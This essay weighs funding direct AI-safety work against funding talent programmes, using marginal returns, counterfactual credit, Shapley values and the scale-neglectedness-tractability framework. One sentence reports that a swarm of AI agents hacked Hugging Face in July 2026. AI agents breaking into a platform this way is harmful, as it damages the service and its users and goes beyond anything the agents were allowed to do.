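# Direct work or removing talent barriers: where the next philanthropic dollar does more against existential risk

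## Two ways to spend a philanthropic dollar

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The usual candidates are advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Philanthropists who want to reduce such risks can pay for direct work, meaning research, policy, engineering or advocacy that itself aims to lower a risk. They can also pay to remove talent barriers, which are things that stop capable people from doing direct work, such as never having heard of the problem or not having a visa. Funders and researchers disagree about which does more good per dollar, and most of the evidence comes from efforts to reduce risk from AI.

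Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing between two grants. The first would pay five researchers at a non-profit laboratory for a year, at $200,000 each including overheads. The second would put twenty people through a three-month training fellowship, at $50,000 a place. (Both prices are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) After a year, the salary grant has produced five researcher-years. The fellowship has produced twenty trained people and whatever research they managed in three months, and nearly all its value depends on what they do next. If a few of them spend decades in the field, the fellowship may lead to far more direct work than the salaries did, which is the main argument for talent programmes. If they leave for other jobs, the donor will have gained little beyond the research they did during the fellowship.

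The fellows might also have entered the field anyway. The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose ten of the twenty fellows take jobs in AI safety, and seven of those ten would have found such jobs without the fellowship. The counterfactual effect is then three careers, plus whatever head start the other seven got. The same reasoning applies to salaries, though this is easier to forget. If another funder would have paid the five researchers, the donor's million frees up a million for that funder, and the counterfactual effect is whatever that funder does with it.

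### The next dollar and the average dollar

A donor deciding today controls only the next grant. Economists call the next dollar given the marginal dollar. A programme's track record reflects the average effect of all the dollars given so far, which can be very different from the effect of the next one. Suppose the fellowship has already spent $3 million, and its staff have always admitted the applicants they rate highest.

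| Grant | Places, by applicant rank | People who enter direct work only because of the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 1–20 | 8 |
| Second $1 million | 21–40 | 5 |
| Third $1 million | 41–60 | 2 |
| Next $1 million | 61–80 | perhaps 1 |

Over its history the programme has brought in fifteen people for $3 million, an average of five per million. That average is accurate, but the next donor would get only about one person per million. The size of the drop depends on how well the staff can pick people. If their ratings were no better than chance, place 70 would be worth as much as place 7. Direct work has the same problem, since a laboratory's director presumably funds the most promising project first.

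Large funders accept that their own giving has diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the biggest funder of AI safety work and also gives heavily to global health. Writing about its global health giving in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) conceded that more funding lowers the cost-effectiveness of the marginal grant, though he still expects there to be more good opportunities than money to fund them. A similar point came up over AI when the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million and do net good with it. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker lukeprog (2026) replied in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* with several reasons why a well-run group might still have a funding gap. One was that more money would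 be useful to the group, but not useful enough to meet the funder's bar at the current margin.

Marginal returns can also exceed the average, typically when a programme is young and the early money has gone on set-up. The standard example is MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder's first grant to what became MATS was $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project of some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. That first $250,000 looks very well spent in hindsight, but no funder can make the same grant again, and any average over the programme's whole life combines it with the cost of the latest hundred places.

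Alexander Berger, the chief executive who wrote the letter, calls many of the funder's best grants "deeply inframarginal". He means that they were good enough that the funder would have made them even on a much smaller budget. The hard part was finding a founder, after which the decision to pay was easy. Such grants are good evidence of the value of looking for founders, but they are little help in deciding where an extra dollar should go.

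### What keeps capable people out

Talent programmes, which people in the field also call capacity building, field-building or talent pipelines, vary a good deal because the barriers do.

Many capable people have never heard a serious argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, or that they could do anything about it. BlueDot Impact runs courses for them. With a team of seven, it has reached more than 7,000 people, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. University groups, podcasts and video channels also introduce people to these arguments, often people who were not looking for them.

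People who know about the problem may still lack the skill to work on it. MATS addresses this, but only for the 4 to 7 per cent of applicants it admits. The Tarbell Fellowship teaches journalists the fundamentals of AI reporting and pays them a stipend while they work in professional newsrooms. The stipend matters because lack of money is a separate barrier. Someone with rent due cannot spend six months reading papers on the chance of a job. CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool, England, starts from the observation that people without financial security, connections or a track record have no cheap, low-risk way into the field.

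The lack of a legal right to work differs from other talent barriers because only a government can remove it. Britain's Global Talent visa, for example, lets a researcher who wins an endorsement work there without a sponsoring employer. A donor can help by paying the application and legal fees or by funding advocacy for looser rules.

The field also has too few experienced people to supervise newcomers, who need help judging which problems are worth a year of work and which results are mistakes. SPAR, a remote mentorship programme, pairs beginners with researchers who can supervise them part-time. 80,000 Hours observes that AI safety has many early-career people and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage when they would be more useful doing something else.

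Finally, a person can have all of this and still find no job. One remedy is to start new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to launch AI safety initiatives. According to *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, with more for exceptional teams.

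One person often faces several of these barriers in turn. A physicist in Lagos may need the course, the fellowship, the visa and then the job, and a donor who funds everything except the job has funded no direct work by her. It is therefore risky to judge a programme by how well it removes the barrier it targets.

### Grants that do both

Few real grants fit one category as clearly as the two in the donor's example. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. This looks like a clear case of funding direct work. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. But Redwood has also run a machine-learning bootcamp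 and taken on university students as interns, one of whom is now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Berger told Smith that regulators could also later hire people who build up expertise at organisations like Redwood.

An academic on a research grant may also teach dozens of students. Policy work can recruit people too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety, which was probably many policymakers' first encounter with the main questions of AI governance. 80,000 Hours also cautions that an academic who cares little for mentoring will not develop much talent, whatever the terms of the grant.

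A grant for training at MATS also pays for some research immediately, because fellows do research under a mentor during the programme. Some projects are hard to classify as either direct work or removing talent barriers. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding, aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by that September, according to *Open Thread 451*. A donor to the institute would be paying for research salaries and also for moving people into the field, since the institute is meant to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

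A rough way to sort such cases is to imagine that everyone funded by the grant leaves the field when the money runs out. The grant was mainly direct work if it has produced most of its value by then, and mainly a talent grant if most of that value is lost. By this test, Redwood's $36 million counts as direct work, the donor's twenty-person fellowship clearly does not, and the mathematicians' case depends on how good their first year is.

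Because of this overlap, a fair comparison counts the laboratory's interns and students as well as its papers, and the fellows' own research as well as the careers that follow the fellowship.

### The size of the field and of its main funder

All the figures here concern AI. Biosecurity and nuclear risk draw on older professions, such as public health and arms control, which have government employers and established training routes, so the headcounts and barriers may differ in those fields.

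80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The later figure is based on a count of roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 400 in total in 2022. The count was made by listing organisations and estimating the relevant staff at each. It mostly omits academics who work on the problem without describing their work that way, and it probably includes too many people from some broad institutes.

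The total is more likely too low than too high. In May 2026 a commenter on lukeprog's post extrapolated the trend to about 1,400, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably an underestimate because the 2025 count had missed staff at AI companies and researchers in universities. The 80,000 Hours guide itself also reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students have full-time AI safety jobs. That would be about nine-tenths of a field of 1,100, which is hard to believe. Either the field is a good deal bigger than the count or BlueDot uses a looser definition of an AI safety job, and quite possibly both are true.

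The training programmes are large compared with the workforce. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run them, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, which is more than the whole workforce counted in 2025. They expect only around 300 to go through fellowships for other kinds of work. Many fellowships last only a few months, so fellows add to the headcount only if they stay in the field.

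Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team covers global catastrophic risks in general but now works mostly on AI. Around May 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed more than 1,270 grants and $440 million for the team's whole history, so 2025 was a very big year for the team. Coefficient Giving reports that it also gave $157 million to technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The two sums are nearly equal, but they are not the full split between talent and direct work, because a separate team makes grants for AI governance and policy.

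The figures for 2026 are less certain. In March Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because its staff had too little time both to enlarge existing grantees and to create new ones. In May lukeprog expected about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and Coefficient Giving's main source of money, with more to come from other donors Coefficient Giving advises. Smith reported that by September Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion across all causes. But it had committed $1 billion for 2026 alone to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. With another $1 billion for AI, nothing would remain for farm animals, biosecurity or housing, so these figures cannot all be money paid out in one year. This may be partly because commitments run ahead of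 grants. At the end of November, Reid counted about $373 million in GiveWell-recommended grants so far that year. The $1 billion for AI is also best read as a plan.

This one funder's decisions matter a great deal to everyone else, since most of the organisations on the 80,000 Hours job board get much of their funding from grants, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Their dependence on this funder may lessen. Anthropic, the AI company, has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It is unclear how much of it will go to existential risk, and many of the company's employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The new money would also depend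 on how well the AI industry does, as Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects much of the existing money already does.

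## The multiplier argument and the credit a programme can claim

The main argument for talent programmes is that they can multiply the good done by direct work. Peter Hurford, a donor in the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), argued in 2015 that if work on a cause does a lot of good, getting other people to work on it could do even more. Hurford called this working one level of "meta" up. His first examples were several charities that claimed to move many dollars to malaria nets for every dollar a donor gave them.

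Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, applies the multiplier argument to careers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Suppose a researcher can spend a little time on her own research, or use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to work in the field for the rest of his career. If a career lasts 40 years and persuading him takes one, the field gets 39 years of work from her and 40 from him, for a total of 79 instead of 40. Bergal calls this almost a factor of 2.

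A donor can't simply carry that factor over into dollars, because the researcher counts only her own time and leaves out the salary somebody has to pay her friend for his forty years of work. For a donor, the multiplier is the amount of direct work a talent programme causes, divided by the amount the same money would have bought outright.

Bergal herself calls this the naive case and says that it depends on some premises. Spelled out in full, there are five:

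1. The recruits are about as good at the work as the people already doing it.
2. It is possible to change people's careers on purpose.
3. The recruits would not have entered the field anyway.
4. They stay.
5. The field can use them.

None of these premises has to hold completely. Suppose the friend is only half as good as the researcher, her persuading has a one-in-five chance of working, and there is an even chance that he would have come anyway. Multiplying the three gives 5 per cent of a forty-year career, or two years of work at her standard, in return for one year of persuading. The argument still works with premises 1 to 3 this weak because a career is so much longer than the effort of starting one. But if the friend leaves after ten years, the gain falls to six months, and she would have done more by spending the year on her own research. The same is true if he spends the time waiting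 for a job.

### How good the recruits are

80,000 Hours describes talent as often heavy-tailed, meaning that the top performers are considerably more productive than their peers. This makes premise 1 hard to judge from a headcount. Suppose ten researchers together produce 100 units of useful work a year. The best produces 40, the next two produce 16 each, and the other seven produce 4 each. The average is 10, but a programme adds only 4 units if it brings in another typical researcher and 40 if it brings in another like the best. A fellowship with one graduate of the highest calibre would therefore add more useful work than a fellowship with nine typical graduates, who would add 36 units between them.

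Open Philanthropy tried to allow for this in its 2020 survey of people in the field. A small group of staff and advisers weighted each of the 217 respondents by the expected value of their career. Most of the weights were below 100 and a few were far higher, so the group evidently thought some recruits were worth many times as much as others. The weights were guesses, and people who had been around longer tended to get higher ones because they had had more time to do something impressive.

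Bergal goes further than premise 1 requires. She thinks many of the marginal hires at organisations such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early, though she admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. In 2021 she was splitting her time between grants for technical safety research and for capacity-building, and she moved to capacity-building full-time partly because she judged it several times more valuable, maybe ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical research are significantly better than they were then, so her estimate of the gap has presumably come down.

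She also asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. He said that Redwood and MATS had represented two different philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done, and that MATS looked at the very least competitive. His view carries some weight because he runs a laboratory, but Redwood also gets staff from MATS. Adam Kaufman, for example, did his MATS placement there, took time off university to stay on, and has worked there since. A laboratory that hires a fellowship's graduates can judge the best of them more easily than the rest.

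### What people say changed their careers

A possible objection to premise 2 is that careers are too chaotic to steer. Bergal's answer rests mostly on two surveys, from 2020 and 2023, in which her team asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, how they had got there.

For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy's advisers nominated people whose careers they thought especially promising. The guidance was that an adviser should be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being magically barred from the field for good. The team invited 242 people and 217 replied, an excellent rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Each respondent received $200. The team asked them to think back as far as their teens, list whatever had raised their expected positive impact above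 that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, and then pick the four things that had mattered most.

They gave 867 answers. In about 38 per cent, they named a particular person, or an organisation, piece of writing or discussion group in or near effective altruism. Between 45 and 50 per cent of the answers had some clear link to effective altruism or neighbouring movements. The rest included things donors cannot fund, such as a supportive family.

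In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose reports that the effects of different efforts varied much less than the survey team had thought they might. The team had considered it plausible that a few efforts would have more than a hundred times the effect of the others. Student and local groups were an exception, with those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard receiving between 40 and 55 per cent of the impact that respondents credited to all such groups. Rose took this as a hint that there might be room to do much more at places like Princeton and MIT. It could also mean that those four groups had something a new group would lack, in which case a donor who funds a new one should expect less impact from it.

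The 2023 survey is the one that advocates of talent programmes usually cite. It had 329 respondents, and one question asked them, without offering any list, for the four most important influences on their current career path. 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Some of the counts she gives are below. (EA Global and EAGx are effective altruism's main conferences, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is an early and prolific writer on AI risk.)

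| Influence | Respondents who named it, of 329 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The 60 per cent is a share of people, easily misread as a share of influence. If everyone filled all four places, there were 1,316 places, and the three most common answers took 186 of them, or about 14 per cent. Other places went to answers like "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". The results are also old, and Bergal warns that they mainly reflect what programmes did between 2020 and 2022. MATS, which received six mentions, had barely started then, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the fellowship in its present form.

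The answers themselves may be unreliable. The funder asked people about programmes it funded, and Bergal concedes that this may have put those programmes in their minds. The team also found some respondents through capacity-building organisations. She says the team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

Even a perfectly candid respondent would have trouble knowing what he would have done otherwise. Kaufman told Bergal that a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub, at a retreat for student AI safety groups, probably got him his job. He may well be right, but he can't observe what would have happened without that conversation, and people probably find it easier to remember a conversation than three years of slowly growing interest.

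The biggest limitation is that both surveys covered people already in the field or on their way into it. Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". For example, a student group might reach 1,000 students, of whom 25 later join the field and name the group in a survey. The survey results would be the same whether none of the 25 would have joined the field without the group or 24 would have, having joined the group because they were already worried about AI. The results would also be the same if the group had put off another thirty students, because those students would never receive the questionnaire.

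This evidence supports premise 2 fairly well. Hundreds of people are unlikely to be mostly wrong about what mattered to them, and donors can fund university groups, career advice and conferences. But the surveys provide little evidence of how many of these people would have entered the field anyway, which is what premise 3 is about.

### Who would have come anyway

Bergal also collected career stories from people whose work she admires. They illustrate the different ways a programme can matter to a person, but she says she cherry-picked them to some extent, so they can't show how common those experiences are.

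Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from Jane Street, a trading firm. In his second year at university, a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours gave him contacts and a clearer idea of what a job in AI safety was like. Without this and a few other nudges, he plausibly would not have gone into the field.

Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, was already doing safety research when he reached MATS in 2023, so the fellowship can't be credited with bringing him into the field. Someone had handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015, and he then took a master's degree and started a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. He does say, however, that Apollo Research, which he founded after MATS, definitely wouldn't exist without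 the fellowship.

Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that having friends at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously sped her up by about six months. Six months is an eightieth of a forty-year career. She adds that having those friends led her to a summer fellowship, so the full effect may be bigger.

Counting alumni in AI safety jobs gives a programme one point for each of these three people. That would be too much credit for a programme that only sped Brewer up, and too little for MATS if Hobbhahn is right about Apollo.

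The best-known estimate for premise 3 is by 80,000 Hours, for BlueDot Impact's courses. 80,000 Hours counts nearly 1,000 of more than 7,000 former students in full-time AI safety jobs, and assumes that the courses made each of them around 10 per cent more likely to join the field. It treats the result, nearly 100 careers, as if BlueDot were directly responsible for them. That is about fourteen careers for each of BlueDot's seven staff.

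The 10 per cent could mean two things, though they give nearly the same result. If it means ten percentage points, about 100 of the 1,000 are in the field because of BlueDot. If it means the courses raised each person's chances by a tenth, about 909 would have entered the field anyway, which leaves 91 who are there because of BlueDot. In both cases, the figure applies only to the people who ended up with jobs. Applying ten percentage points to all 7,000 would give 700 careers, which 80,000 Hours does not claim.

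80,000 Hours introduces the 10 per cent with the words "even if", as a cautious figure, and gives no measurement to support it. The answer depends entirely on this figure. The 1,000 is also doubtful, so the table below includes a column for half as many.

| Assumed effect of the courses | Careers, if 1,000 alumni have such jobs | Careers, if 500 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 |
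| 10% | 100 | 50 |
| 30% | 300 | 150 |

The range is 5 to 300. People who sign up for a course on AI safety are already much more interested in the subject than most, which is a reason to give the programme a low share of the credit. But someone with a vague interest who doesn't know that jobs in AI safety exist may need this kind of course, and for that person 30 per cent might be too low.

Even the result at the bottom of the table isn't obviously bad. If BlueDot has had seven staff since it began in 2021, they have put in about 35 years of work. Five extra careers would match that if each lasted seven years and the recruits were as good as the staff. This calculation leaves out the volunteers and others who lead the course discussions, and 80,000 Hours says in a note that its own estimate does too. The note lists other omissions that pull in both directions: future students, past students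 who have yet to find a job, and those who will leave. 80,000 Hours still thinks 100 is a reasonable approximation. It would be safer to say that BlueDot has probably been worth its staff's time, but that nobody has established by how much.

### Several programmes, one career

BlueDot's courses are rarely the only influence on the people who take them. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, got a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined a small weekly dining-hall discussion group on the subject, went to a long workshop in California, and took a research bootcamp the following winter, through which he came to know the people at Constellation. Whoever ran each of these could reasonably count him as a success, and if they all do, the field's annual reports will count him five times.

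Overlap like this seems normal. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its users, 59 per cent of respondents said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global, had also influenced their career plans.

Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compared the problem to one at the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Different groups there estimated the deaths from different diseases, each with its own methods, and some deaths ended up in two or three of the totals. For one country, the estimates for the four leading causes of death added up to more than the total number of deaths.

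But the comparison is inexact, because such statistics assign each death one main cause, while a career can have several necessary causes. If each programme reports its counterfactual effect, several can correctly claim full credit for the same career.

Take an invented student, Ada. A university group tells her about the problem, a course teaches her the basics, and a fellowship gets her a first job, after which she does 12 years of research. If any one of the three had been missing, she would have become an accountant. Suppose also that each programme spends, for every Ada it finds, as much as 5 years of research would cost. (This includes what it spends on the students who come to nothing.)

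Without the group, none of the research would have happened, so the group's counterfactual effect is 12 years of research. The same is true of the course and the fellowship. Each cost as much as 5 years of research, so each can report a multiplier of 12/5, or 2.4. Together they claim 36 years but produced only 12. They cost as much as 15 years of research, so the multiplier for the whole chain is 12/15, or 0.8. A funder who paid for all three would have got more research by hiring researchers directly.

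*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* points out that when several parties are all needed for a benefit, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole benefit, and so do all of them together. This seems paradoxical only if the individual impacts are added up, which is a mistake.

People who want figures that add up can use Shapley values, which come from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on how to divide the gains from co-operation. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe it as the party's expected contribution in a random ordering. In Ada's case, the first two programmes to join add nothing and the last adds 12. Each of the three programmes comes last in two of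 the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4. The three values sum to 12, and each programme's multiplier is now 0.8, the same as for the chain as a whole.

The two methods also give different results when programmes can substitute for each other. Suppose Ada needs the group, but after that either the course or the fellowship would be enough.

| Order of joining | Group adds | Course adds | Fellowship adds |
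|---|---|---|---|
| Group, course, fellowship | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Group, fellowship, course | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Course, group, fellowship | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Course, fellowship, group | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fellowship, group, course | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fellowship, course, group | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **8** | **2** | **2** |
| **Counterfactual effect** | **12** | **0** | **0** |

The course and the fellowship would each now recruit Ada without the other, so neither has a counterfactual effect while the other runs. A donor could close either one and lose nothing, but a donor who closed both because each had no effect by this measure would lose Ada.

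Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that they are better than counterfactuals, and admits to enthusiasm "on the verge of partisanship". But for a single decision, with everyone else's behaviour more or less fixed, the counterfactual effect is the right guide for a donor, because it depends on what others will do. In the case where Ada needs all three programmes, suppose the group and the course have their money for the year, and the fellowship will close without a grant. The donor is then choosing between 12 years of research and none, and should make the grant, which costs 5. A donor who relied on the Shapley value of 4 would turn down an excellent grant. If another funder is about to rescue the fellowship anyway, the donor's counterfactual effect is close to zero, but the Shapley value calculated for the three programmes is still 4.

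This reasoning fails when several donors use it at the same time. If none of the three programmes has money yet, and three donors each assume the other two will pay, then each expects to get 12 years for 5. All three pay, and together they spend 15 to get 12. Calculating Shapley values would have revealed the problem, but so would talking to each other, because they could then have compared 12 with 15 directly. Shapley values are more useful for comparing programmes' track records without crediting the same career five times.

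They are also very hard to calculate. Côté and Steuwer, writing about aid and development charities, point out that this takes far more than a record of past results, because one has to know what every hypothetical combination of parties would have produced. Ada's three programmes have eight combinations, counting the one with no programmes. The five stops on Wu's route have 32, including those where he does the bootcamp but never gets the book.

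Coefficient Giving is unusual in funding most of the stops on a typical route: university groups, 80,000 Hours, BlueDot, MATS and Constellation. It can therefore skip the division of credit and ask what the whole chain costs per additional career, but it can't add up its grantees' alumni figures. A small donor can treat Coefficient Giving's grants as fixed and use the counterfactual effect, if they have some idea whether Coefficient Giving would have filled the gap itself.

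### The meta trap

Hurford stated the multiplier argument mainly to raise a concern about it. He agreed with the logic and donated to organisations of this sort himself, but he thought effective altruism risked falling into what he called a meta trap.

One of Hurford's worries was the length of the chain between the donor and any actual good. He imagined a donor who pays someone to find volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new student groups, the groups bring in students, and the students graduate and give money to effective charities. He had funded a version of this. If five steps each have an 80 per cent chance of working, all five work about a third of the time, and if each has an even chance, all five work 3 per cent of the time. Hurford thought people were bad at noticing this, just as they tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one. He wanted more scrutiny for each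 extra step, though he thought a long chain could still be worth funding if the benefit was large enough to make up for the small chance of success.

He also worried that the argument has no natural stopping place. If persuading a friend to do research beats doing research, then persuading him to recruit other people looks better still, and those people should presumably recruit too. At college Hurford used to joke about a Club Club, whose members would meet only to discuss how to recruit more members for Club Club. All the value in the chain comes from people who eventually do some direct work, so at some point recruiting must stop being more valuable than the work itself, but the argument gives no way to tell when.

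Some AI safety programmes are also several steps removed from research. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship to help students build AI safety groups at their universities, so a donor to Kairos is paying to train people who will recruit others who may do the research. But according to 80,000 Hours, most participants so far have gone on to pursue research roles. 80,000 Hours considers this a problem because it thinks the field is short of recruiters. However, it makes Hurford's worry less pressing than it would be if the participants had all stayed to run fellowships.

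Rohin Shah, who was running a local effective altruism group and helping to co-ordinate others, extended the list a year later. Every chain he knew of ended in direct work somewhere, so he didn't expect a Club Club, but he did expect people to overestimate how much direct work resulted. If four organisations in a chain each overstate their effect by 50%, the one at the top will overstate its final effect by a factor of about five. Each organisation may also work towards whatever it counts. A student group that counts pledges to give to charity can use free food and social pressure to get more of them from students who soon drop out. The same could happen to a fellowship that counts alumni in AI safety jobs.

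Shah worried most about the difference between the average dollar and the next one. Outreach organisations tend to do many different things, and a new dollar usually pays for the least effective. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity, claimed at the time to raise an average of $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah considered those assumptions very pessimistic, but said he wouldn't be surprised if, under them, the next dollar raised less than a dollar. He thought most such organisations were doing great work and should have more money than they did. He worried that funders might in future give them large sums because of impressive ratios.

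Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Hurford that the people running these organisations already knew the arguments, and that everybody agreed the movement shouldn't spend everything on growing itself. He thought the important questions were how much it was spending and whether that was too much, and said Hurford had addressed neither. Todd put the share at less than 5 per cent of the movement's resources, and guessed that the best share was 10 to 20 per cent. Hurford was dividing his own giving evenly, and Todd pointed out that such spending would have to grow tenfold if the whole movement did the same. A reader added up the organisations' budgets and got a little under 10 per cent, then about 5 per cent ($3.2 million against $62 million) after corrections from Todd. These figures even included research into which charities are best, which Hurford had never meant to criticise.

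This was a strong reply to Hurford in 2015, though Todd's own organisation stood to gain from it. It doesn't carry over to AI safety now. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away about as much as the funder spent on technical AI safety research. Even if the funder's AI governance grants equalled those two sums combined, the team would account for about a quarter of the total, more than the 10 to 20 per cent Todd recommended. The team also funds some work outside AI, and its share would be smaller if the total included safety research spending by AI companies and governments. Todd's figure was also a guess about a movement that mostly gave to global health. Still, anyone who thinks talent programmes are short of money today needs a different argument from his.

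Bergal still calls capacity-building massively underrated, but her complaint is mostly that the people who could be doing this work are much less excited about it than she and her colleagues are.

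## Scale, neglectedness and tractability applied to talent

People in effective altruism usually call a kind of work underrated based on its scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do, neglectedness is how little money or work already goes into it, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed the criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. They were informal, and it wasn't clear how to quantify tractability. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a method in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each criterion a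 unit.

The table applies these units to an invented field that spends $1 billion a year on a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

| Criterion | Unit | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | 0.1 percentage points less risk for each 1% solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | 0.2% solved for each 1% more money |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | 0.1% more money for each extra $1 million |

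Multiplying the three factors gives good done ÷ extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. The other terms cancel because "% of the problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of tractability, and "% increase in resources" is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness. In the invented field, an extra million dollars reduces risk by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

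*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) explains that neglectedness in this form is one divided by the amount already spent. An extra $1 million is 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion field and 10 per cent of a $10 million field, so a small field gets a high score whether or not money would help there. Wiebe (2019), in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, finds the percentage term artificial because donors give dollars. Wiebe would rather ask directly how much of the problem an extra dollar would solve, and use the amount already spent only as a guide to how far returns have diminished.

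### What counts as the problem

The formula's result depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is a particularly promising part of that field, and anyone promoting a cause can raise its score by redefining it. A shortage of AI safety researchers is likewise a narrow problem within the broader problem of AI risk.

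A talent shortage matters only because the missing researchers would have reduced the risk. If an analyst lists the shortage as a separate problem, its scale is therefore the amount of risk that filling the posts would remove, which is easy to overstate. Say the risk of extinction from AI is 10 per cent, and would be 8 per cent if every useful post had a capable person in it. Ending the shortage is then worth two percentage points. If the analyst counts all ten, on the ground that nobody can solve the problem without people, talent programmes will look five times better than they are.

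80,000 Hours tells analysts to assess scale and neglectedness for the same problem. An analyst who measures scale by the whole risk but neglectedness by the budget of talent programmes alone is assessing two different problems.

Even with the right figure, the analyst can count the same two points twice. If the list has ten points for the risk from AI and another two for the talent shortage, a donor who adds them, perhaps to compare AI with biosecurity, will credit the cause with removing twelve points of a ten-point risk. 80,000 Hours also lets analysts include the value of building a movement in a problem's scale, so the score for AI may already include some credit for recruiting people.

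It is simpler to treat existential risk as one problem, with direct work and removing talent barriers as two budgets for reducing it. Scale is then the same for a dollar from either budget, which leaves only tractability and neglectedness to compare.

### Counting dollars and counting workers

Neglectedness also depends on whether resources are measured in dollars or people. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* uses dollars for some causes, with about $400 million a year going to the fight against factory farming and $6–10 billion of philanthropy to climate change. For AI alignment and control, it counts people, probably around 1,000 of them. The framework article's scoring table converts between the two. A tenfold difference in resources changes the score by two points, and a problem with $100 million a year gets the same 6 points as one with 1,000 full-time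 staff, which implies $100,000 a year per worker.

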